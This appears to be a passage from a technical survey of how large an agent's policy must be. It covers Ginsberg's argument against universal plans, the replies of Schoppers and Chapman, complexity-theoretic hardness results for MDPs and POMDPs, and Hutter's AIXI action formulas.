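Fifty thousand gates are a tiny part of a modern chip, so twenty sensors pose no practical problem. But with 100 sensors, Shannon's estimate is about 1.3 × 10²⁸ gates.

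Even with twenty sensors, the circuit saves no space over a table. The table has 1,048,576 rows of one bit each. Writing down the circuit requires the kind of each gate and the source of its two inputs, which takes about 34 bits per gate, or a little over a million bits for 31,000 gates. For a typical plan, no other notation would be much shorter than the table. There are fewer than 2^(N − 10) descriptions shorter than N − 10 bits, so in any given language fewer than one in a thousand tables of N bits has a description that saves more than ten bits.

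Ginsberg argues that a rough version of the plan would not be much smaller. A robot might move 1.5 inches instead of the ideal 1.6, but even the yes-or-no decision whether to act takes exponentially many gates. Allowing some wrong decisions also makes little difference. If the agent with twenty sensors may choose wrongly in one situation out of ten, each circuit is an acceptable substitute for up to about 2^492,000 plans. Covering all plans would still take at least 2^556,000 circuits, and circuits need about 17,300 gates before there are that many different ones.

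This calculation weights every situation equally. An agent meets some situations far more often than others, and a designer can make use of this, as the builders of the partial eight-piece chess tables did. Ginsberg says he does not consider it impractical to plan for all reasonably likely contingencies.

### Readings that cannot occur together

The assumption that every combination of readings can occur is rarely true. Ginsberg's main example is a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Suppose that for each ordered pair of blocks, it has a sensor that reports whether the first block sits directly on the second. That makes 72 sensors and 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, combinations of readings. Most of these are impossible, since two blocks can't sit on each other and no block can sit on two others. Nine blocks can form only 4,596,553 different sets of stacks.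 A circuit has to give the right answer only for those, and the designer can let it do anything for the rest.

Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, rejects Ginsberg's estimate for this reason. He calculates circuit size from w, the number of combinations that can occur, and finds that it should grow on average in proportion to w/log w. For the nine blocks, w/log₂ w is about 200,000, whereas 2⁷²/72 is about 6.6 × 10¹⁹. Even with this correction, growth remains exponential in most domains because w itself grows so quickly. Schoppers puts w at about N^N for N blocks.

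Schoppers's actual plans for stacking N blocks grow only as N³, much more slowly than even the corrected estimate of N^N. For nine blocks, N³ is 729 and N^N is about 387 million. He attributes the difference to variables. A plan with a variable x can contain the single rule "if some block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table". A circuit that receives only the raw readings needs separate wiring for each block that x might be.

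He also derives a general formula for the expected size of a plan with variables:

(w / log w)^(1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v)).

Here p is the number of preconditions per action, v is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. One can understand the exponent by comparing two trees of the same depth, one that spells out every possible object and splits into p + (b − 1)v branches at each level, and one that uses variables and splits into only p. If no precondition introduces a variable, v is 0 and the exponent is 1, so using variables doesn't reduce the size. With two preconditions, one of which introduces a variable with nine possible objects, the exponent is 1/log₂ 10, or about 0.30. Apart from constant factors, this reduces a size of 200,000 to about 40.

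Extra work when the agent runs the plan offsets some of this saving. To use a rule about "some block x", the agent has to search the scene for a block that fits. The plan is short partly because it doesn't include the search procedure.

### Agents with memory

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objects that the argument does not apply to agents with memory. He and Philip Agre had written Pengi, a program that plays a video game. Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes gives poor advice. But Pengi's visual system keeps some information from one moment to the next, so Pengi can act differently on identical sensor readings, which a universal plan by definition can't do.

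Chapman cites a result by John Tsotsos on how much circuitry vision requires. If a system processes an image in a single pass, without memory and without any limits on what the image might contain, the circuitry it needs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Adding a small amount of memory can reduce that growth to linear.

Memory does not shorten the description of a typical policy, however. An agent with memory can respond to its whole observation history, and n sensors can produce 2^(nT) different histories of T steps. There are therefore many more policies but no more short descriptions, because a circuit and the initial contents of its memory are still specified by a string of bits. Memory helps with policies whose computation splits into steps that can reuse the same gates, and a typical policy does not split in this way. Chapman's objection about memory therefore depends on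 his other objection, that useful policies are not typical.

### From typical policies to useful ones

As Chapman points out, the counting argument is a proof about arbitrary functions, not just those that map sensor readings to actions. One could also use it to conclude that vision is impossible because it takes exponential computation in the number of pixels, or that a company's data processing takes exponential work in the number of records. Computers can do both because these functions have a lot of structure. Many inputs never occur, and a program can sort the others into a few categories with little computation.

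Some policies need far fewer gates than a typical policy. Suppose the agent with twenty sensors should act whenever an odd number of them read 1. The table for this rule has 1,048,576 rows, like every other table for twenty sensors, but a circuit for it needs only 19 gates. The first gate checks whether exactly one of the first two sensors reads 1, and each later gate combines the result so far with one more sensor in the same way.

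Ginsberg knew that useful plans might be unusually small. He noted that a plan would be trivial if one of the sensors reported "you should take action 1 now". But he objected that Schoppers had assumed, without defending the assumption, that the problems robots face have small plans, and he gave two reasons to doubt it.

A chess player who sees a winning combination thinks something like "I'll attack the queen, it will have to go there, and then I can give mate". If the opponent leaves the queen where it is, the player takes it and expects to win somehow. A universal plan, by contrast, has to cover every reply in full detail, and the best move may be quite different if one piece stands a square further along.

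The second is a new version of the story about the baby. The robot puts down the first block, and while it fetches the second, the baby moves the first. The robot puts the first block back, and the baby moves it again. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom, and the choice might depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg concludes that the right action depends sensitively on many readings, and sees no reason to expect a small plan for it.

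Sensitivity alone is weak evidence that a policy has no short description. Changing any one of the twenty sensors always reverses the odd-number rule's decision, but 19 gates are enough to compute the rule. Sensitivity is stronger evidence that a policy has no short decision tree of the kind Schoppers describes. A tree for the odd-number rule has to test every sensor on every path, so it has more than a million endpoints, while a decision diagram needs only 39 tests. The length of a policy therefore depends on the language it is written in as well as on the task.

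Still, Ginsberg was right that his opponents needed to give an argument. Nobody had a small circuit for dealing with babies, and the fact that some sensitive functions are simple doesn't show that this one is. He couldn't easily have proved the opposite either, because proving that a particular task requires a large circuit is notoriously difficult.

Abu Mostafa (1986) gives the word "structure" a more exact meaning. It assigns several numbers to each function of N yes-or-no variables, all on a scale from about 0 to N bits. One measures the resources needed to implement the function, and is related to the size of its smallest circuit. Another measures the function's randomness, or "lack of structure", and is based on Kolmogorov–Chaitin complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

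A function can have a short definition and still need a large circuit. One example is the first plan for twenty sensors, in the numerical order of the plans' tables, that no circuit with fewer than 30,000 gates implements. The count above guarantees that such a plan exists, and the previous sentence defines it completely. A short program could find it by trying every smaller circuit, although the search would take longer than any computer could run. A policy that has structure, in the sense of a short description, may therefore be useless to an agent that has to respond quickly.

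### Why the argument does not rule out planners

Ginsberg asks why his argument doesn't show that planning is impossible too, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates.

His answer is that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a machine could presumably imitate their methods. He calls this argument delicate because it rests on an intuition about people and on the belief that the environment behaves predictably. Chapman quotes the remark about predictability in reply, since a world regular enough for planning to work might also be regular enough to allow a compact plan.

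One can go further than Chapman did. Suppose a planner with m bits of memory always chooses an action within t steps. An engineer could draw its whole computation as a circuit without memory, in which each step becomes a layer of gates that computes the next memory contents from the previous ones. This circuit has roughly m × t gates. It responds to every situation exactly as the planner does, so it is a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense. For a planner with a million bits of memory that needs up to a billion steps, the circuit would have about 10¹⁵ gates. That is too many to build, but ten trillion times fewer than the 10²⁸ gates of a typical plan for 100 sensors.

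If a task has a reasonably fast planner, its universal plan is far from typical. The counting argument alone gives no reason to prefer the planner to the universal plan, or the reverse. The planner's advantage is that it reuses the same gates a billion times, while a circuit for the universal plan needs a new layer for every step.

### Chapman's block-stacking program

Chapman supported his reply with a program, Blockhead, that solves the fruitcake problem. Philosophers also use that name for an imaginary machine described by Ned Block. Chapman's program copies the rightmost stack of blocks, so it can spell "fruitcake" if that stack does. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10⁵⁶) configurations, and says it acts correctly in all of them.

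Blockhead consists of a 152-gate circuit that makes the decisions and a visual system that gives the circuit information about a few marked places in the scene. A *visual marker* is a pointer to one place in the image, and the circuit has no access to anything unmarked. For each marker, the visual system indicates whether it is over a block, the table or empty space, and gives the block's letter if there is one. It also indicates whether two markers are in the same place.

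The circuit can move its markers in four ways. It can *warp* one marker to another's position, or *walk* a marker a given distance in some direction. It can make a marker *jump* across empty space to the next object. It can also use the visual system to *find* a place that fits a description, such as a block with the letter e, and put a marker there. To move a block, the circuit indicates one marker for the block and another for the destination.

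The program starts by finding any block at all with its first marker. It walks the marker down, one block's height at a time, until the marker is inside the table, and then walks it back up by one. The marker is now on the lowest block of some stack. It jumps to the right until there is nothing left to jump to, which brings it to the bottom of the model. From there Blockhead repeats the same routine for each letter:

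```
repeat:
    find a block with the same letter as the marked block of the model
    while other blocks are on top of it, move the topmost one to the table
    put the block you found on top of the copy
    move the marker on the model up by one block
    if the marker is now over empty space, stop
```

The first block of the copy goes on the table. To check whether a block is free, Blockhead places two markers on it, moves one up until it reaches empty space, then moves it back down by one. If the two markers are then in the same place, nothing is on top of the block. Another marker stays on the table, and the fifth marks the top of the copy.

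The routine does not refer to the number of blocks or the positions of the others. Specifying which of the 45! configurations the blocks are in would take about 186 bits, which the circuit never receives all at once. Chapman explains that when you dig out a block, you don't care what is on top of it and just want to put all of it on the table. The same action is therefore right in an enormous number of situations. The markers' positions provide the memory the circuit needs, and the half-built copy records how much of the work is done. By Schoppers's later estimate of w/log w, a typical plan for this many situations would need more than 10⁵³ gates.

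The figure of 152 gates excludes the whole visual system, whose internal workings were not realistic. In principle the system took an array of pixels as its input, but Chapman says that it actually read the positions and letters of the blocks directly from the simulator's data. It therefore didn't have to separate objects from their background, recognise shapes or cope with noise. The operation that finds a block with a given letter also performs much of the computation, because it requires a search through all the blocks.

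Including that search would not make the growth exponential again. A letter takes five bits, and comparing two letters takes nine gates, so 45 comparisons take 405 gates. Selecting one of the matches takes some more. A circuit that recognises blocks in a camera image would be far larger, but its size would depend on the image and the kinds of objects in it, and it would not need a separate part for each of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

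Ginsberg had already criticised a similar shortcut. Nilsson had built a universal plan for "fruitcake" by giving his agent sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first in order to clear another. Ginsberg found it "hardly surprising" that the problem became easy. Chapman's markers are less open to this criticism, because he did not design them for the fruitcake problem. They are a small part of the visual system he had used for Pengi, and he cites evidence that human vision has similar operations, though for colours instead of letters. If an agent can use the same visual system for many tasks, it is reasonable to leave that system out when comparing the sizes of plans for those tasks, but it should still be counted in the size of the agent.

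The demonstration also concerns an easy problem. Chapman calls Blockhead a trivial system that he wrote in a day, and says that any design that could not solve the problem easily would be deficient. The program finishes the copy without trying to use the fewest moves, which would be much harder. It shows that a huge number of situations need not require a huge plan, but leaves open whether the choice between disciplining a baby and locking it in the bathroom also has a small circuit. Chapman acknowledges that even Pengi is specific to its game, does not improve with practice, and fails to detect certain kinds of novelty.

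### Stored reactions as a cache

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans on different grounds. It compares them to a cache, a store of answers that a computer keeps to avoid working them out again. The agent stores reactions for classes of situations, which takes up space but reduces its average response time. Schoppers thinks Ginsberg was arguing for one extreme, in which an agent saves space but takes longer to respond. He considers both extremes undesirable and defends only a move towards more storage.

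Suppose a robot takes a millisecond to look up a stored reaction and a second to plan one. If the stored reactions cover 90 percent of the situations it meets, its average response time falls from a second to about a tenth of a second, but the other 10 percent of situations still take a full second. Whether that delay matters depends on which situations are missing. The robot has time to plan when it meets an unusual arrangement of blocks that are standing still, but not when a tower is falling in an unusual way.

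Ginsberg doubted that the saving mattered much. The only result he knew of came from Schoppers's doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), which showed that a decision tree reduced the time needed to find the stored plan for a situation by about 30 percent. He thought most of the effort went into deciding what to do when there is no stored plan. He also pointed out that a stored reaction does not improve if the agent has more time. This is acceptable for walking or playing a video game, but not for tasks in which extra thought improves the result.

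Nilsson had suggested a compromise, in which some entries of the plan tell the agent to start planning. Ginsberg accepted that this works, but said that it turns the universal plan into a method for compressing plans the agent already has. Chapman rejected such hybrids because he thought they combined the heavy computation of planning with the short-sightedness of stored reactions. The later success of the poker program Libratus, a hybrid of this kind, is evidence against his view.

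*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg 1989) begins with a point on which Ginsberg thought he and his two critics agreed. Some reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while others cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Schoppers was by then defending his plans as caches, and Ginsberg had never objected to preparing for likely events. They still disagreed about how much an agent should store and whether research on storing plans was important.

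Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, later praised the ingenuity of both sides but judged that the papers did not settle the question by formal standards. They then proved that small and fast universal plans are very unlikely to exist for some planning problems. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* treats universal plans as one way of representing a large set of plans compactly. Schoppers had described them similarly in 1987, writing that one universal plan compactly represents every classical plan.

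Ginsberg's count remains correct for arbitrary functions, so no notation can give every policy a short description. A conditional plan can be much shorter than its table only if the task has regularities that the plan's language can express, such as interchangeable blocks or details that don't affect the next action. Counting the situations is not enough to tell whether a task has such regularities. Showing that it does requires finding the short plan, as Chapman did for the blocks.

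A plan may also leave some details to whoever carries it out. Chapman observes that people's plans can be much simpler than the activity they describe, because their users can be relied on to act sensibly. A recipe can call for a cup of chopped onions in a few words only because the cook already knows how to find an onion and chop it.

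## Short, fast and findable policies

An agent sees the product of two large prime numbers and must type one of the primes. A program for this policy takes two lines:

```
for d = 2, 3, 4, ...
    if d divides the number, type d and stop
```

This method, trial division, always finds the smaller prime. But if each prime has 1,024 bits, as in many encryption keys, the program has to try about 10³⁰⁸ divisors. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would take more than 10²⁸² years.

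A lookup table for the same policy would have about 10⁶¹⁰ rows, one for each product of two such primes. The table is impossible only because it has so many rows. Each row is easy to write, since one can pick two primes and multiply them. If someone could store the table in numerical order, the agent would need only about 2,000 comparisons to find the right row.

Nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. The best known methods are much faster than trial division but still far too slow to be practical at this size. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, so a short, fast program may exist that nobody has found.

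A policy that is feasible to store may therefore be infeasible to run or to find. In fact, a policy can be any two of short, fast and findable without being the third:

| Policy | Short | Fast | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if an odd number of sensors read 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Factor by trial division | yes | no | yes |
| Look up seven-piece chess endings | no (18.4 terabytes) | yes | yes |
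| Play as the best tournament chess program that fits in eight megabytes | yes | yes | no |

### What counts as fast

Computer scientists usually call a program fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Trial division does not run in polynomial time, because the input's length is measured in bits, and every two bits added to the number being factored double the number of divisors to try.

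The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time program solves. *NP* contains those for which such a program can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For example, it may be hard to tell whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but it is easy to check a proposed colouring. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

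P is part of NP, which is part of PSPACE. A problem is *complete* for NP or PSPACE if it belongs to the class and a fast program for it would yield fast programs for every other problem in the class. Three-colouring is complete for NP, and Hex is complete for PSPACE. Nearly all experts believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Many hardness results about policies therefore depend on the assumption that such classes differ.

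### Acting on partial information

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how the difficulty of finding an optimal policy depends on what the agent can see. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the whole state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If the problem description lists every state, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an optimal policy. If the agent sees nothing, its only policies are fixed plans, and finding the best one is NP-complete. With partial observations, as in the problem with the tiger and the two doors, finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete.

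A designer has to find a policy only once, so a long computation might be acceptable if the agent could then run the policy with little memory and computation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, for some partially observable problems, most likely no amount of preparation would let an agent choose optimal actions with a polynomial amount of memory and computation.

An agent can update its belief state quickly, with about one multiplication for each pair of states, but it lacks a fast rule for getting from belief states to actions. A slow alternative is to plan at run time by searching through every possible course of future actions and observations. A program for this search is short, so the theorem excludes only policies that are both compact and fast.

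### A proof with Arthur and Merlin

An agent that sees everything can face the same obstacle if its world has too many states to list. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, consider worlds whose state is n bits, where each bit's next value depends only on the action and a few of the current bits. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, but describing how the world changes takes only one small table per bit for each action.

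Earlier results had shown that finding an optimal policy from such a description is hard, but they left open whether a compact one always exists. A solution can be hard to find even when it is short to write down. For example, finding a three-colouring of a network can be hard, though any three-colouring that exists can be written down using two bits per point.

Allender and colleagues proved that some of these worlds have no compact policy that performs even moderately well. They assume, as most experts believe, that some problems in PSPACE have no circuits of polynomial size. If so, there is a family of worlds in which, for infinitely many n, no circuit with at most n¹⁰ gates computes a policy that earns more than 1/n¹⁰ of the best possible reward. The same holds for any other powers of n. Paolo Liberatore independently obtained similar results in the same year, but his did not cover approximately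 optimal policies.

The proof uses Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem about conversations between two parties, Arthur and Merlin. Arthur is a fast program that can flip coins, while Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. Suppose Merlin claims that the player to move can force a win from some Hex position. Arthur asks questions that depend on his coin flips, and after a polynomial number of steps he accepts or rejects the claim. Shamir's theorem guarantees that Arthur has a procedure that always lets Merlin convince him of a true claim but almost certainly rejects a false one, whatever Merlin answers.

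The argument then has five steps:

1. Turn the conversation into a decision problem. The state is the entire contents of Arthur's memory. When it is Merlin's turn, the agent chooses the next bit of his answer. At other times, the world flips Arthur's coin or carries out one step of his program. The agent receives a reward of 1 if Arthur accepts and 0 otherwise.
2. This world has a short description, because in a single step of a program each bit of memory depends on only a few others.
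3. The agent's policy is now a strategy for Merlin, and its expected reward is the probability that Arthur accepts. The best possible expected reward is therefore 1 if the Hex position is a win and nearly 0 if it isn't.
4. Suppose a small circuit computed a policy that earned at least 1/q of the best possible reward. One could then simulate the conversation 10q times, using the circuit for Merlin's answers. If the position is a win, the probability that Arthur never accepts is at most about 1 in 22,000. If it isn't, he almost certainly rejects every time.
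5. The simulation would therefore solve Hex with a small circuit, since one can replace the coin flips with fixed bits without making the circuit much larger. Because Hex is complete for PSPACE, every problem in PSPACE would then have small circuits, which contradicts the assumption.

The simulation works even if nobody knows whether the circuit contains a good policy, because a bad Merlin can't fool Arthur.

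Allender and colleagues conclude that the barrier is "representational rather than just computational". But an optimal policy still has a short description, as in the partially observable case. A short program can search every possible continuation of the conversation, one branch at a time, with a polynomial amount of memory, though it would usually take exponential time. The theorem concerns circuits of polynomial size, which are quick to evaluate.

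### Simple worlds with complex values

A learning system may try to represent the dynamics of its world or a *value function* instead of a policy. A value function gives the expected total reward from each state if the agent acts optimally from then on.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a world with simple dynamics and a more complex value function. The state is a string of n bits, and the agent may flip any two of them at each step. It receives a reward when all the bits are 0. It can reach that state from 10110100, for example, in two steps. If the number of 1s is odd, the agent never succeeds, because flipping two bits always leaves the number odd. A circuit that computes the value function must therefore distinguish odd counts of 1s from even ones.

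Zhu and colleagues consider circuits with a fixed *depth*, meaning that the longest path through the gates does not grow with n. Each gate may take any number of inputs. Such circuits can compute the dynamics with a polynomial number of gates, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that they need exponentially many to tell odd from even.

This result requires no unproven assumption, but it holds only when depth is limited. Without that limit, a chain of n − 1 gates can tell odd from even, as in the example with twenty sensors. The world also has a simple optimal policy, which is to flip the first two 1s.

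Zhu and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict the dynamics, rewards and optimal values in five simulated robot tasks. In all five, the networks made the largest errors on the values. However, another learning algorithm had estimated those values, so some of their apparent complexity may come from that algorithm's mistakes.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs worlds with larger gaps. In one, the agent sees a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". It can give up immediately for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables to true or false one at a time and receive 1 if the formula is true and 0 if not. The dynamics are simple, but the right first move depends on whether any assignment makes the formula true. Deciding that is an NP-complete problem, so no fast program plays optimally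 unless P = NP.

But an agent in this world can always earn at least half the maximum, whatever the formula, by giving up. Feng and Zhong's theorem, unlike that of Allender and colleagues, is therefore compatible with a trivial policy that does fairly well.

In another of Feng and Zhong's worlds, even the optimal policy is simple. The agent sees a diagram of logic gates whose values are missing. At each step it picks a gate, and the world fills in the gate's value if its inputs are known. The agent is rewarded only if the final gate's value is 1. One optimal policy is to keep picking blank gates whose inputs are known. The value of the starting state depends on the final gate's output, which is *P-complete* to compute. A program can compute it in polynomial time, but running many steps in parallel probably wouldn't make it much faster. The agent can therefore act optimally without having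 a quick way to tell how well it will do.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) applies this result to training language models with rewards. If some problems in P are too hard for shallow circuits, neural networks with a fixed number of layers cannot represent such value functions at any reasonable size. A network may therefore need extra reasoning steps, rather than a single pass, to estimate values.

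Feng and Zhong suggest that dynamics may be the easiest to represent, followed by policies and then values. If there are only a few actions, policies are never much harder to represent than values, because a circuit that computes the value of each action can compare those values and pick the best action. But dynamics can be harder to represent than policies, as with the chopping robot, which needs only three memory states however complicated the physics of splintering wood may be.

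### Limits on time and memory

Running time can matter even among programs of similar length. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) consider policies whose programs are below a fixed length, which may be very large. They compare two time limits, such as n² and n³ steps for a state of n bits. They prove that, for some decision problem, a policy can act optimally within a constant multiple of the longer limit, while every policy that keeps to the shorter limit does arbitrarily worse. The proof does not assume that P and NP differ, but the decision problem is artificial.

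In a second theorem, the best policy under the shorter limit performs perfectly on the training tasks but fails on infinitely many longer ones. Ghugare and colleagues tested a similar idea with neural networks that apply the same block of parameters several times before each action. In most of the discrete tasks, performance improved with more repetitions, often peaking at five. They also trained networks on short tasks from 4 × 4 Lights Out puzzles and tested them on longer ones. The repeating network made clear progress on the longer tasks, while the ordinary networks solved almost none.

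An agent that can choose each action quickly may still take a very long time to finish. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short policy solves it. On odd moves, the player moves the smallest disk one peg further in the same direction, and on even moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. With d disks this takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, the fewest possible. At one move per second, 64 disks would take about 585 billion years.

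*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) studies planning policies whose form guarantees that they stop after a polynomial number of actions. No such policy solves Towers of Hanoi, even though the policy above is short. Unless NP equals PSPACE, no such policy solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Performance can decline gradually as an agent's memory shrinks. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) prove a lower bound on the reward that any controller with B bits of memory must lose. In their example, an agent moves at random around a ring of K positions and has to report where it is. Sometimes a beacon gives its exact position, but otherwise the agent learns only how far it has just moved. For any given movement reading, it can make at most 2ᴮ different guesses, one for each memory state. Since all K positions are equally likely,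 its guesses without the beacon are right at most 2ᴮ/K of the time.

With 1,024 positions, ten bits are enough for a perfect score. When there is no beacon, the agent is right half the time with nine bits and a quarter of the time with eight. Kutay and colleagues describe a controller that achieves exactly these rates if the sensor never fails. No other controller with the same number of bits can do better, however slow its program or however long a designer searches for it.

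### Finding a small policy

Even a small table can be infeasible to find. One example is a quiz about a logical formula with 100 variables. In each round, a quizmaster secretly picks a clause at random and names its three variables, one at a time. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each and wins if at least one answer makes the clause true. If the agent has no memory, its policy is a table with 100 rows of one bit each. It is sure to win every round only if its table makes every clause true, so finding such a table means solving the formula, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables.

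Memory adds to the number of candidates. With only two actions and two observations, there are about 10²³ controllers with ten states. Limiting the controller's size makes the problem easier in one respect. If the world's description lists every state, a fast program can calculate the expected utility of any given small controller, so deciding whether some small controller reaches a given score is in NP instead of PSPACE.

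Designers often fix a controller's size before they optimise anything else. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) presents a method for finding one controller that works in a set of similar worlds. The method runs a quick solver on a sample of these worlds, records how much memory each solution uses for each observation, and uses the largest of these amounts to set the controller's size. This keeps the computation manageable, but a better controller might need more states than the quick solver used.

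A problem can be easy even when a common method for solving it is slow. *Policy iteration* is a standard method that starts with any policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches to better actions and repeats. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this can take more than polynomial time even if every action has a predictable effect. Yet Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown that other methods solve such problems very quickly on parallel computers.

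A designer also has to be able to tell whether a policy is correct. In one family of problems in *Choosing What to Observe* (2026), an agent observes n yes-or-no facts and has to give the one explanation that fits them. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations has a different explanation, so a lookup table would need 2ⁿ entries, but a circuit whose size is proportional to n can compute the answers. In the paper's more general class of problems, checking whether a given circuit is right for every observation is as hard as proving that a logical formula is always true.

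In *Memory Limited Strategy Optimization*, Ho, Zhao and Jia propose searching only among simple policies. Ideally they would measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. Even finding the smallest decision diagram for a known policy is NP-hard, because the size depends on the order of the tests. They therefore draw diagrams at random and measure each one's complexity by its estimated size in bits.

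With 1,000 bits of memory, their formula allows up to 24 tests. The program picks a number of tests within that limit, connects them at random, and tries the resulting policy in a simulation. It seldom tries two diagrams for the same policy, because there are only slightly more diagrams than policies. For four input bits, there are 65,806 diagrams of the kind it generates and 65,536 policies.

The search aims for a policy that is good enough rather than the best. If it draws 1,000 diagrams at random, the chance is over 99.99 percent that at least one is among the best one percent of those it could have drawn. Ho, Zhao and Jia applied the method to Witsenhausen's problem, a well-known control problem in which two controllers with different information must cooperate. They found a policy that was 40 times simpler than an existing one and performed less than 5 percent worse.

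This approach depends on good policies being reasonably common among the simple ones. Chapman's circuit for stacking blocks has only 152 gates, but drawing circuits of that size at random would almost certainly never produce it. The best one percent of those random circuits would probably all be useless for the task.

### Do worst cases matter?

An engineer might reply that hardness theorems concern the hardest problems in a class, and often apply only to optimal policies. A theorem about infinitely many values of n doesn't rule out a compact policy for the one problem the engineer has to solve.

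Standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy for a large MDP as a table, and existing methods can turn the table into a decision tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search for smaller trees that do nearly as well. For an MDP with 1.5 million states, the method made the tree 90 percent smaller while losing 1 percent of the optimal performance.

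Such savings are plausible when the same action is right across large regions of the state space. For example, if a pump needs to run whenever the water in a tank is below a certain level, its policy is short because it needs only one threshold. Under the assumptions of a theorem in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026), describing an optimal policy takes asymptotically as many bits as describing the boundaries between regions with different actions. A policy may therefore still be long if its boundaries are intricate.

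Accepting a less than optimal policy does not always make a compact one possible, however. In the worlds that Allender and colleagues constructed, compact policies can't earn even a small fraction of the best possible reward. They add that some of these worlds can be chosen so that every compact policy does very badly in a non-negligible fraction of states.

Factoring also appears to be hard in typical cases. If someone multiplies two random 1,024-bit primes, no known program for an ordinary computer can recover them in a reasonable time. People use such numbers for encryption because they are hard to factor. An engineer therefore has more reason to hope for a compact policy in a task that nobody made difficult on purpose, such as chopping tree trunks, than in one that an opponent designed.

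## Formal agents that search over programs

Someone who only wants to define ideal behaviour can ignore how much memory and computation it takes to store, run and find a policy. The best-known definition of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. It specifies in one line how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about. When theorists limit the agent's computation, they have to choose a program for some machine instead of a policy, which changes how they compare agents.

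### Two formulas for the same action

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins with an agent that knows the probabilities of its world. The agent acts first and then receives an observation, which includes a reward. It repeats this for m cycles. An environment q is a function that gives the next observation for every sequence of actions so far, and μ(q) is the probability that the agent faces q. V(π, q) is the total reward that policy π collects in environment q. The best policy has the highest expected total:

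π* = argmax_π Σ_q μ(q) · V(π, q),

where "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. This formula compares whole policies. Another formula computes one action at a time by alternating between maximising and averaging:

a₁ = argmax_a₁ Σ_o₁ max_a₂ Σ_o₂ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · μ(o₁ … oₘ | a₁ … aₘ).

The last factor is the probability that the world responds to these actions with these observations. The agent evaluates the formula from right to left. It averages over the last observation, picks the best last action for every possible history, averages over the observation before that, and continues back to the first action. After each new observation, it applies the formula again to the remaining cycles with updated probabilities.

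For example, suppose an agent may press a button on a machine twice. The blue button always pays 0.6. The red button pays 1 every time if the machine is generous and 0 every time if it is mean, and each has a probability of 0.5. The agent has six distinct policies:

| First press | Second press | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | 1.0 |
| red | red if the first press paid 1, otherwise blue | 1.3 |
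| red | blue if the first press paid 1, otherwise red | 0.8 |
| red | blue | 1.1 |
| blue | blue | 1.2 |
| blue | red | 1.1 |

The whole-policy formula picks the policy worth 1.3. The alternating formula starts with the second press. If red has paid 1, the best second press is red, which pays another 1. If red has paid 0, the best second press is blue, worth 0.6. Pressing red first is therefore worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3. Pressing blue first reveals nothing about the machine, so the best second press is blue again, for a total of 1.2. The agent presses red and then responds to the payment as the best policy does. An agent that considered only the next reward would have pressed blue first, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

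Hutter states a theorem that the two formulas always lead to the same actions. The reason is that a policy can assign any action to any history, so choosing the best policy amounts to choosing the best action for each history separately. The alternating formula requires far less work. With two actions, two observations and ten cycles, it examines 4¹⁰, or about a million, courses of events, while there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. (If others can predict the agent's policy and respond to it, choosing a policy and choosing single actions can lead to different behaviour, which is the subject of updateless decision theory.)

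The two formulas can also disagree if the agent cannot follow every policy. Suppose the agent can only follow a fixed plan. Its best plan is to press blue twice, for 1.2. The alternating formula still selects red for the first press, because it assumes that the agent will respond to the payment. But a fixed plan that starts with red gets at most 1.1. Designers of limited agents therefore have to compare whole programs, since the best first action depends on what the rest of the program can do.

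### A short definition of an incomputable agent

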